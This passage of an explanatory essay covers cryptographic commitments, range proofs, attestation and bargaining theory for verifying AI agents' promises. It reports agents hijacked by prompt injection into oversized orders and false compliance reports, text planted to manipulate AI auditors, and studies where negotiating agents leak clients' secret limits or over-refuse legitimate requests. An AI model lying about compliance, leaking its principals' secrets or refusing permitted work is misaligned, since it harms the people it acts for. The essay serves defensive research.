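where r is a random number that the prover also keeps secret. G and H are public elements of a group, usually points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points together, but there is no known practical way to find the number k for which H = kG. This is the discrete logarithm problem.

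A small example replaces the points with numbers modulo 11, with G = 1 and H = 3. If the prover seals v = 7 using r = 2, then C = 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. But v = 4 with r = 3 also gives 2, and so does every other value of v with exactly one r. A verifier who sees only C = 2 therefore learns nothing about v, however powerful its computer is.

In this toy version, the prover could later claim that v was 4. Finding the r to support the lie was easy because everyone can see that H = 3G. With real points, a prover who could open the same C in two ways would have vG + rH = v′G + r′H, and could rearrange this to get

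H = ((v - v′) / (r′ - r)) G

That would solve the discrete logarithm problem. So v stays hidden unconditionally, but it stays fixed only as long as nobody can find k. Whoever chooses G and H must also ensure that nobody knows k from the start.

Pedersen commitments are useful for checking limits because anyone can do arithmetic on them. Given C and a public cap, the verifier computes

cap × G - C = (cap - v)G - rH

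which is a commitment to cap - v. The verifier has made it without knowing v, and the order is within the limit if cap - v isn't negative.

Numbers in the group wrap around, so -5 is the same as a huge positive number. The prover therefore has to show that cap - v lies between 0 and 2³² - 1. If v is above the cap, cap - v wraps around to a number far too big to fit in 32 bits. The prover has to show that v is in the same range too, or it could commit to an order of -1, which is below any cap.

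The simplest way to prove such a range is to commit to each of the 32 binary digits separately and prove that each is 0 or 1 without showing which. The verifier then adds these commitments with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and checks that the sum matches the original commitment. In Gopalakrishna's version of this method, the proof is 28.3 kB, and proving and verifying each take about three quarters of a second. A newer method called Bulletproofs produces a 608-byte proof, and doubling the number of digits adds 64 bytes.

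### An order within a client's limit

Gopalakrishna applied this to a trading agent that prepares a $7.35 million order for a client with a $10 million limit. A separate risk agent has to know whether the order is within the limit, but doesn't need to know the amount.

1. A gateway, which is a small program with no language model in it, issues a request. It contains a fresh random number, the order's reference, the version of the rule and the identities of the two agents.
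2. A program next to the order data commits to 735,000,000 cents. It proves that this number and the remaining 265,000,000 both fit in 32 bits.
3. The gateway checks the proof against a copy of the rule that the firm's governance team has signed.
4. The risk agent gets the answer "allow" and a reference to an audit log. The log holds the commitment and a hash of the proof, but not the amount.

The prover has to include every detail of the request in the hash that generates the challenge, so a proof for one request can't be reused for another.

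On one virtual processor core, proving took 6.2 ms, verifying took 1.0 ms and the proof was 608 bytes. Gopalakrishna quotes these figures for the limit check, but they cover only one range and the check needs two. Two separate proofs would take about 12 ms to make and 2 ms to verify, which is still quick enough for all but the tightest of the 10 to 50 ms budgets that Gopalakrishna allows for real-time tool calls. By the paper's formula, a single proof covering both ranges would be 672 bytes.

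Gopalakrishna also ran eleven adversarial experiments, and the system behaved as intended in all of them. The main attacks were:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the standard software to prove that $12.5 million is within the limit | It refuses |
| Change one bit of a valid proof | The gateway rejects it |
| Reuse a valid proof for another request, or after the rule has changed | The gateway rejects it |
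| Publish a looser rule without the governance team's signature | The gateway rejects it |
| Edit an old entry in the audit log | A later check detects the change |
| Pass off a 2 as a binary digit, in 2,000 random forgeries | The gateway accepts none |

The 2,000 failed forgeries are very weak evidence of security, since random guessing would also fail against much weaker systems. Gopalakrishna calls them a sanity check and relies on the published security proofs for soundness. The tests on reused proofs and unsigned rules are more informative, because the defences against them depend on the new code.

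Neither MCP nor A2A has a place for such a proof, so Gopalakrishna added an attachment that works with both. The gateway refuses any order that lacks a required proof. Like a wrapper, the gateway protects the limit only if every order must go through it.

### Why not just ask the agent?

The risk agent can't rely on the trading agent to report truthfully whether the order is within the limit. The models that Shi and colleagues tested often broke their own announcements, and even a well-meaning agent can be hijacked by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. An attacker who can make the agent place an oversized order this way can also make it report that the order is within the limit. With the gateway, the hijacked agent can still make false claims, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

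Language models also make mistakes with numbers and can answer the same question differently each time, whereas checking a proof is a fixed calculation. A statement like "I checked, it's within policy" doesn't identify the order or the version of the policy, so the agent's owner can dispute it later.

The method works only for rules that reduce to arithmetic and logic. It can't check whether a message is suitable for a particular client. A language model would have to judge that, and the gateway could only record what the model was asked and what it answered.

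Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. An agent that could choose the cap could find any amount up to $10 million, to the cent, with about 30 questions that each halve the remaining range. This is another reason to let only the governance team set rules. Observers can also see when checks take place, and a burst of checks suggests heavy trading.

### From a number to a promise

The limit check establishes only a fact about a number. A verifier needs to know more to rely on an agent's promise, and methods differ in what they establish.

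| Claim | What can establish it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A value meets a rule | A range proof | Whether it is the true value |
| A given program produced an output | A proof of computation | What will run next time |
| A given program is running now | Hardware attestation | What that program will do |
| The agent will act as promised | A proof about the program, attestation that it is running, and control of the relevant actions | Anything the proof's assumptions leave out |

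In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) distinguish evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a policy allows its request, and evidence of what it then did. Their proof ties a request to one agent, one policy and one set of circumstances. But an agent could still prove that a payment of €100 is allowed and then send €1,000. They describe this gap between the authorised action and the executed one as a central open problem.

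In the trading case, the exchange could close the gap. It has to know the amount anyway, so the trading agent could send v and r with the order, and the exchange could check that they match the commitment the gateway approved.

### Proving that a model produced an output

A company that sells access to a large model could secretly substitute a cheaper one. To rule this out, it could publish a commitment to the model's weights and then prove that each answer came from running the model with those weights on the customer's input. The customer would learn nothing about the weights.

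One general tool for this is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs an ordinary program and records the machine's state after every step. It then produces a proof that each state follows from the one before according to the program's instructions. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zkVM in an identity system called BAID, which uses a commitment to an agent's program as the agent's identity. A thief could attach a stolen digital key to a different program, but that program would fail BAID's check.

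Proving a language model's computation takes a long time, because the model performs billions of operations for each word and the proof has to cover them all. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters. That is more than 60,000 times as long as the 32-bit range proof took. The proof was 183 kB and took 2.4 seconds to verify. Gopalakrishna gives a proving time of about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, and leaves such proofs out of the gateway for that reason.

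*NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait for a proof by proving each layer of a network separately. With enough machines, the whole proof takes only as long as the slowest layer, though the total work doesn't fall. The proofs are about 6.9 kB per layer, but that figure is for layers up to 768 units wide, and those in Llama-2-7B are 4,096 wide.

The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* is much faster. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 ms, and then reveals only the ones along a path through the network. The customer can check these in about 12 ms. However, the prover also has to reveal the weights along the path, so this isn't a zero-knowledge proof. One check can also miss an error elsewhere in the network. The protocol seems better suited to a customer who audits thousands of answers than to one who needs certainty about a single large deal.

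A verifier with access to the model could instead rerun it on recorded inputs and compare the results. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, found that this works much better for some models than for others, with the most repeatable of nine models being 5.8 times as consistent as the least. Zhou also gives a formula for how much cheating could go undetected. After 100 reruns without a mismatch, up to about 3% of the outputs could still have come from another program, at 95% confidence.

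All of these methods apply to an output that already exists. A verifier can still use them to control what happens next by refusing to act on any output without a proof. But a proof of computation shows only which weights produced an output. If a developer trained a model to cheat, its outputs would still pass the check.

### Attestation by hardware

Attestation needs much less computation for large programs, because it replaces most of the mathematics with trust in a chip. The chip loads a program into an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, and computes a hash of the program, known as its measurement. It then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key certified by the manufacturer. The verifier supplies a fresh random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

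A measurement only identifies a program. To know how the program behaves, the verifier must have read the code, trust someone who has, or have a proof about it. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock therefore combines attestation with a formal proof.

In principle, this could work even for a secret program. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any statement with a reasonably short, checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. One such statement is "The program with this measurement never spends the escrow, and here is a formal proof." A firm could therefore convince a partner of it without revealing the program or the formal proof, though the firm would still have to find the formal proof first.

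Attestation can't guarantee that an agent will do something, because the owner can always switch the machine off. It can also miss changes in what the agent can do. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified to write and test code picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's program hasn't changed, so its measurement and its identity under BAID stay the same. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's complete list of tools in its certificate and refusing access if the list changes. But when a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only the tool's public description, so its operator could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

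### A valid proof about a false number

Suppose the trading agent's real order is for $12.5 million, which exceeds the limit. The agent could instead commit to $7.35 million and produce a valid proof that this number is below the limit. A range proof applies to whatever number the prover committed to, which may not be the number in the firm's records. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

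One remedy is to run the proving program next to the records and have the record system sign the commitment. The trading agent then never handles the number. This still leaves a distant verifier unable to tell which program made the commitment, so Gopalakrishna also proposes pairing the proof with attestation:

1. The gateway issues one random number, to be used in both the report and the proof.
2. A program in an enclave reads the order from the records and commits to the amount.
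3. The enclave's signed report includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the random number and the order's reference.
4. The program includes a hash of that report in the calculation that generates the proof's challenge.

Step 3 prevents anyone from attaching a genuine report to a different commitment, and step 4 prevents anyone from attaching a valid proof to a different report. The governance team also signs the measurement of the one program allowed to make these proofs, so a hijacked agent can't substitute its own program.

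Gopalakrishna has tested this only against a mock authority, whose signing key anyone can work out. The tests show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects a request when any of them fails. They provide no evidence that the scheme would stop someone who controls the machine. They also exposed a problem in an early version, where the prover always used attestation but the gateway expected it only when a rule required it, so every proof failed when no rule did.

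Real hardware would add another difficulty, because an enclave in Amazon's cloud has no network connection of its own. The program inside has to fetch the order through a host machine that the attacker may control. Gopalakrishna proposes encrypting the connection from inside the enclave to the record system and building the means of recognising that system into the measured program. The host could then delay the data but not change it. Nobody has yet built or timed this connection for the gateway.

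The records could also be wrong. If a clerk enters the wrong amount, the conclusion will be false even if every later step works correctly.

### Binding yourself to secret rules

In the proofs described so far, the rule is public and only the data is secret. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how to keep the rule secret as well. They study mechanisms, which are rules that turn what people report into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a sale. The organiser of a mechanism normally binds itself by publishing the rules in advance. In their scheme, it instead publishes a commitment to the rules and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that they have the properties participants care about, such as giving nobody a reason to lie. Afterwards, it proves that it followed the rules.

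For example, a seller might accept as little as $70 for a painting but not want to advertise this. The seller commits to a sealed price of $70, and the buyer then states the most it would pay. If that is at least $70, the buyer pays $70. Otherwise there is no sale. The buyer has no reason to understate its limit, because its answer affects only whether it gets the painting, not what it pays.

If the buyer says $100, the seller opens the commitment and the price is $70. If the buyer says $60, the seller uses a range proof to show that the sealed price is higher, and the buyer never learns by how much. Without the commitment, the seller could have waited to hear "$100" and then claimed that its price had been $99, like the auctioneer who adds a fake bid.

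Canetti and colleagues do this for any mechanism and without a mediator. Many of the attacks that Sun and colleagues described exploited the mediator. An agent could use the same approach to commit to cooperating if an offer is good enough, without revealing its threshold.

The seller can still refuse to hand over the painting, so the buyer also needs an escrow or a penalty.

### What the verifier still has to trust

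With attestation, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its signing keys. The governance team's key matters just as much, because anyone who stole it could sign a new limit of 2³¹ cents (about $21.5 million), and the $12.5 million order would then pass with a valid proof.

The rule itself may also be badly designed, which cryptography can't fix. For example, a limit on each order doesn't prevent the trading agent from splitting $12.5 million into two orders of $6.25 million, each provably within the limit.

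Some proof systems need a one-time setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Groth16, which Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández used for their prototype, needs this setup, but Bulletproofs does not.

Software bugs can also let a prover cheat. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a flaw that their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, a widely used zkVM. The library accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could forge a whole class of equations. The flaw affected only programs that used the library, and the developers have fixed it.

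Finally, the verifier has to trust that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI has made that assumption less certain. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the schemes, and they said the threat was not immediate. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This would include Curve25519, which Gopalakrishna's fast version depends on.

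The same advice flags pairing-based cryptography, which includes Groth16. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation has also warned that today's computers can attack the cryptography in privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. But the Foundation considers ordinary Ethereum wallets safe, and these also use a 256-bit curve, so Valsorda's inference may be too broad.

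If Valsorda is right about Curve25519, an attacker could open a Pedersen commitment to any number, and the gateway's limit checks would no longer be reliable. The amounts in old commitments would stay secret, because their secrecy doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. Other proof systems, such as STARKs, use hash functions instead of elliptic curves, but their proofs are larger.

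## Risks to the agent that is modelled: lost privacy and exploitation

Even an honest agent can lose by letting the other side read its internals, because a reader can find out how much it is willing to pay, or find situations in which it makes mistakes. Its owner might still prefer to let the other side read everything, because keeping the internals secret takes extra work and some of the cryptography that does it may be weaker than people thought.

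### What a price limit is worth

Suppose a buyer values a good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. Both gain at any price in between. If they split the difference, the price is 60 and each gains 20. Now suppose the seller can read the buyer's code and see that its limit is 80. The seller asks 79 and refuses to bargain. The buyer gains 1 by accepting and nothing by walking away, so it accepts, and the seller's gain rises from 20 to 39.

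This works only because the buyer will take any profitable deal. If the buyer's code visibly rejected every price above 60, the seller would do best to sell at 60. But the seller could likewise commit to rejecting every price below 79, and the two would then be in a commitment race.

Secrecy can also prevent worthwhile sales. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 41 to 100, and that a buyer will accept any price at least 1 below its limit. If the seller names a single price p, its average gain is (p - 40)(100 - p)/60, which is highest at p = 70. A buyer with a limit of 80 then gains 10, but the half of buyers with limits of 70 or less buy nothing, even though the good costs the seller only 40. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private limits, no voluntary procedure can, in general, both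 remove every reason to lie and guarantee every worthwhile sale.

Language models that knew the other side's limit have taken less than half of the gain from bargaining, although game theory predicts that they would take most of it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain against itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and an offer at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the asking price. When one side knew both limits and the other knew only a range, the informed side got 28% to 42% of the gain. The uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed side made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

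A seller's lack of negotiating skill does little to protect a buyer whose limit is known, since a one-line program can ask for 1 less than that limit. Training can also make models tougher negotiators. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it got better deals and became less honest. When they trained buyer and seller together, the seller came out ahead and the two gained less in total than untrained models did.

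More openness between agents doesn't reliably increase their total gain. In one trading game from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), giving agents full instead of coarse information about each other lowered the total for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, but raised it for GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%.

### Searching for an agent's mistakes

An agent can also lose to someone who has run it many times and learned where it fails. The best-measured case is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights.

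The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into blunders that people easily avoid.

An agent that lets a partner simulate it gives that partner the same kind of access, since the partner then has a copy it can run as often as it likes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three defences could make such access safe.

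| Defence | Against attacks it had trained on | Against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples of the attack to KataGo's training | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost up to 92% of games to an adversary that took 8% as much computation as the defence |
| Alternate attack and defence for nine rounds | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% of games to an adversary that took less than 5% as much computation |
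| Use a different kind of neural network | No such training | Lost to the same general kind of attack |

The defences made KataGo harder to exploit, especially when it had more time to search. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, said they didn't do more because the troublesome positions are rare when the program trains against itself. The positions also come in an enormous number of variants, so fixing the one or two that each adversary finds leaves the rest.

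*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later combined two kinds of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 games from the original adversary. This is weak evidence of safety, because the first two defences in the table also did well against old attacks and then failed against new ones.

Agents that play games other than Go can also be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of several methods for training agents in two-player games. An opponent trained to beat these agents eventually succeeded against every method. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the researchers ran that test only once per agent. An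 agent's results against ordinary opponents are therefore a poor guide to how it will do against one that has studied it.

Bargaining carries the same danger. Suppose one sales pitch in 1,000 would make the buyer's agent accept a price of 79. A seller who meets the agent once is unlikely to use such a pitch, but a seller with a copy of the agent can try thousands beforehand and will probably find one. The buyer could limit the number of test runs, but an honest verifier needs just as many to catch a fault that rare, so any limit low enough to hinder the seller would also make verification less reliable.

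### What agents give away in conversation

An agent's behaviour can reveal its limit even if its code is private. Suppose the buyer's agent starts at 40 and closes half of the remaining distance to its limit in each round. If its second offer is 60, a seller who knows the rule can calculate the limit as 2 × 60 - 40 = 80.

Language models also leak facts outright. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that each acted for a client and talked to someone whose interests opposed the client's. In one example, an agent is selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000, and its client has told it to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. The agent reveals the minimum when asked, then accepts $11,500 and adds that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

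Nine of the models mostly resisted such probing. Three others rarely leaked, but only because they refused so much, including reasonable requests from their own clients. The remaining model fell in between. The table gives the share of conversations with each kind of failure, with results from a fresh set of tests in brackets.

| Group | Leaked a secret | Revealed a private limit | Refused a legitimate request |
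|---|---|---|---|
| Nine selective models | 12% (18%) | 2% (9%) | 14% (9%) |
| Three models that over-refused | 3% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 67% (82%) |

Li and Shi tried a prompt with seven rules about loyalty, and trained smaller models to imitate a well-prompted one. With both remedies, fewer leaks came with more refusals.

Agents can leak secrets even when they are told what is secret. An earlier benchmark, *MAGPIE* (2025), ran negotiations between agents in two versions. In one, the instructions listed the private items and the penalties for disclosing them, and in the other each agent had to work out from its role what was sensitive. According to Li and Shi, the agents leaked a lot of private information even with explicit instructions, although they were collaborating and nobody was trying to extract secrets. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes two leaks in which the agent supported a legitimate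 request with a private fact that the other side hadn't asked for.

An agent can't leak a price limit it was never given. The buyer could keep its limit of 80 in a wrapper that blocks any higher bid, and tell the agent only to get a good price. Each blocked bid would still give the agent a hint about the limit, which the agent could pass on.

### Disclosing only to a counterpart that has bound itself

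The buyer and seller would both like to avoid losing worthwhile sales, but the buyer can't safely reveal its limit unless the seller has promised not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, make the disclosure itself part of the commitment. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then decides both whether to disclose its owner's private information and how to act. For the bargain, the buyer's program could be:

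```
if the seller's program is the agreed one:
    disclose the limit and trade at the midpoint
otherwise: disclose nothing and don't trade
```

The seller's program does the same with the seller's cost. When the two programs interact, the buyer's program discloses a limit of 80, the seller's program discloses a cost of 40, and they trade at 60. If the seller instead submits a program that asks for 1 less than the buyer's limit, that program never learns the limit and makes no sale, so the seller gains 0 instead of 20.

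DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that programs like these can sustain any outcome that meets two conditions:

- The players could bring the outcome about if they all knew each other's private information.
- Whatever a player's private information is, the outcome gives that player at least as much on average as the others could hold it down to while keeping their own information secret from it.

Every efficient outcome that meets the second condition is therefore available, where "efficient" means that no change could help one player without hurting another. In the bargain, either side can hold the other to a payoff of 0 by refusing to trade, so prices of 60 and 79 both qualify. As with Tennenholtz's theorem, the players still have to agree on which deal to enforce.

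The theorem also assumes that the programs bind their owners, that any randomness comes from a source both sides trust, and that nobody can disclose false information. Without that last assumption, the buyer would claim a limit of 50 and pay 45. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges did not include verified disclosure, so it covered only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying, which excludes trading at the midpoint.

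The table compares three arrangements when the buyer's limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 41 to 100.

| Arrangement | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Worthwhile sales made |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is hidden and the seller asks 70 | 15 | 7.75 | Half |
| The seller reads the limit and asks for 1 less | 29.5 | 1 | All |
| The buyer discloses the limit to a seller bound to the midpoint | 15.25 | 15.25 | All |

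Conditional disclosure leaves the seller slightly better off than not knowing the buyer's limit, and it leaves no buyer worse off. But the seller would much rather read the limit without promising anything in return. The buyer can get the midpoint only if its limit is still private, so an agent that has already published its code can't offer disclosure in exchange for a promise.

The simple program has CliqueBot's weakness of accepting only one exact text. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a second version from Oesterheld's ε-program. This version runs the other program to see whether that program would disclose and whether it would then act as agreed. As before, it skips these checks with a small probability ε, and shared random numbers make all the programs skip together.

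An agent that cheats can gain from the skipped checks, but by at most u((1 - ε)⁻² - 1), where u is the largest payoff any player could get. If u is 60, the bound is about 6.5 for ε = 0.05 and 1.2 for ε = 0.01. The program also cuts some simulations short, so it occasionally punishes a partner that would have cooperated.

A more basic obstacle is that the other side has to read the program before the deal. If the limit is written in the program, the other side sees it before the condition on disclosing it can apply. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, which is difficult for a neural network whose parts aren't cleanly divided. Another suggestion is a secure box in which copies of the agents inspect each other in full. The copies may report only what the programs decide, and the box erases its contents if one tries to send out anything else. In 2023,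 DiGiovanni and Clifton considered the whole scheme an ideal that no existing AI system or human institution could meet.

Even a perfect box can't hide what its result implies. A seller with a cost of 40 who is told to trade at 60 can work out that the buyer's limit is 80, and could ask for 79 the next time the two meet. The theorem covers only a single deal, so the agreement also has to restrict later use of the information. The two could instead fix a price of 60 in advance and each say yes or no. A yes from the buyer would then reveal only that its limit is above 60, but they would lose every sale that needed a different price.

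### When silence gives the answer away

Staying silent may not protect an agent that could easily prove the facts. Suppose the seller always charges the midpoint between its cost and the limit it expects the buyer to have, and buyers can either prove their limits or stay silent. If every buyer stays silent, the seller expects a limit of 70.5 and charges about 55. A buyer with a limit of 50 can prove it and pay 45 instead, so every buyer with a below-average limit does the same.

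The seller now knows that a silent buyer has a limit of at least 71, so it expects 85.5 and charges about 63. A buyer with a limit of 80 does better by proving it and paying 60. The average limit among silent buyers rises again, and more of them prove their limits, until only a buyer with a limit of 100 gains nothing by it. The seller therefore learns every limit, even though disclosure is voluntary. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

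Unravelling depends on disclosure being worthwhile. If the seller instead charges 1 less than any limit it learns, a buyer with a limit of 80 gains only 1 by proving it. Buyers with limits above 70 can then stay silent and pay 70, while those with lower limits prove them and gain 1. In another equilibrium, the seller assumes that any silent buyer has the highest limit, and asks 99. Almost every buyer then has to disclose, and the buyer with a limit of 80 gains 1, compared with 10 when nobody could prove anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) also concludes, for a general class of such games, that merely being able to disclose evidence can leave its holder worse off, and that the result is hard to predict.

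An agent may also have an innocent reason for staying silent. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory. The territory is worth 1, and the second country would win a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If the first country thinks a strong army and a weak one are equally likely, its best offer is a share of 0.2, which a weak country accepts. A strong country expects 0.6 from fighting, so it fights.

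The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The strong country therefore stays silent and goes to war. With conditional disclosure, it admits the inspectors only if the first country has bound itself to offer 0.7 and not to attack the weak point. Each side then gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

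If the country could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof, it would not need the conditional agreement. But it could also no longer cite the weak point as a reason to stay silent. Better tools for proving a single fact protect an agent's other secrets, but they also make a refusal to prove that fact look more suspicious.

### Intermediaries that report only a verdict

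A trusted third party could inspect the secrets and tell the other side only what it needs to know. People already use auditors this way, and Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes giving the job to AI. Two organisations would jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine all of one organisation's data and could ask for anything that seemed missing. It would then report to both sides its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether it noticed attempts to distort the result. Afterwards, the auditor's operator would delete the data.

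Forethought, a research organisation, also describes a neutral mediator that hears both sides' private positions and proposes a deal. It acknowledges that the mediator can't always remove the incentive to lie. If the buyer claims it will pay at most 55 and the seller claims it will accept no less than 65, each hoping for a better price, the mediator finds no deal even though both would accept 60. An auditor that can check these limits against the parties' own records avoids this problem, but it has to see far more of their private information.

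To trust the intermediary, both sides need to know which program is running and that nobody has biased it towards one side. They also need assurance that it can't keep the data or send it out by a hidden route. Attestation can help with the first point, but the others require tests and proofs about the program. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't yet available.

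The auditor's input may also be false, since the organisation under inspection controls the records and could doctor them or plant text meant to manipulate the auditor. Forethought suggests building systems that try to tell a real environment from a fake one, and measuring how often they succeed. It proposes starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits.

A language model that holds both sides' secrets could also leak them, as Li and Shi's negotiators did. A fixed form with no free text would make that much harder. The parties should also cap the number of questions, since a few yes-or-no answers can reveal a party's limit. If the intermediary receives a copy of an agent, it has to destroy the copy along with the data, or someone could later use the copy to search for the agent's mistakes.

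Confidential intermediaries can also help people cooperate against everyone else. Two rival sellers could give a mediator their costs and get back a shared price, and their customers would see only that the prices matched. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible abuses. It still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against such groups, but it leaves open which ones.

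## Risks to the agent that does the modelling: manipulation

Studying another agent closely can also harm the agent doing it. That agent may discover a threat that it is better off obeying, adapt to an opponent that is steering it, follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, or run a model that works against it. Researchers have recorded thousands of successful attacks with hidden instructions, but the danger from hostile models is still only theoretical.

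### Threats that work because someone looks

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best choice depends on what the other driver does. Going straight is better against a driver who swerves (4 instead of 3), and swerving is better against one who goes straight (1 instead of 0). If the other driver goes straight with probability q, going straight yields 4(1 - q) on average and swerving yields 3 - 2q, so going straight is better if q is below one half.

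Suppose two programs, Red and Blue, play this game, and Red's code makes it go straight whatever Blue does. If Blue reads the code, its best move is to swerve, so Red gets 4 and Blue gets 1. If Blue can't read the code and thinks Red is only 30% likely to go straight, Blue goes straight too and both get 0.

Once Red's code is fixed, Blue gains by reading it. But Red's designer may have made Red always go straight only because they knew Blue would read its opponent's code and choose the best response. Against a Blue that swerves half the time without reading the code, always going straight would get Red an average of 2, no more than always swerving would.

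*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when both sides see this advantage. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat themselves, so each wants to bind itself first. Here, "first" means before learning of the opponent's commitment, whatever the clock time. An agent that binds itself on Friday, unaware of its opponent's Monday commitment, is as free of the opponent's influence as if it had bound itself before Monday.

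Suppose each program can either commit to going straight before looking, or look first and then choose, and that two programs that both look agree to swerve. A program that commits gets 4 against one that looks and 0 against one that has also committed. A program that looks gets 3 against another that looks and 1 against one that has committed. These are the payoffs of Chicken again. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each commits half the time and a quarter of their meetings end in a crash. Each averages 2, although they would each get 3 if both looked first.

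Agents in a hurry may also make poorly considered commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely but use different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's ordinary demand as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war. People seldom end up in such fights, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI could bind itself more easily than a person, by changing its own code, and might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem.

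### Ways out of the race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written widely on decision theory, replied that only agents that react foolishly to commitments get into such races. Suppose two people have to divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, and would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average by demanding $6, and so would do better to ask for $5.

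In Chicken, this policy means swerving slightly less than three quarters of the time against a program that is bound to go straight. That program then averages just under 3, less than it would get if both swerved. Blue also does worse, averaging about 0.75 instead of the 1 it would get by always swerving.

The policy deters only opponents that take it into account before they commit. If Red bound itself without considering how Blue would respond, following the policy hurts Blue and prevents nothing. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but worried that people might build agents that don't. Yudkowsky's example also gives no general rule for deciding what is fair, and he has acknowledged a basic structural problem that nobody knows how to solve.

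Another reply is that an agent can choose its policy before it reads the other agent's code. An updateless agent follows the policy that seemed best before it received a piece of information, even if a different action looks better afterwards. Blue could decide in advance to go straight whatever it finds in Red's code. Then reading the code can't make Blue give in, and a designer who knows this has no reason to write a threat into Red.

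This makes looking harmless, but Blue can still choose a bad policy. If Blue initially thinks its opponents go straight 30% of the time, always going straight seems best, with an expected payoff of 2.8 against 2.4 for swerving. If Red reasons the same way, they crash. Blue could learn more about its opponents before settling on a policy, but then it might learn of the threats it wanted to be immune to. Even thinking about what an opponent has reason to do is a rough way of modelling it. Kokotajlo sees the decision to become updateless as part of the race, because it amounts to making many commitments at once.

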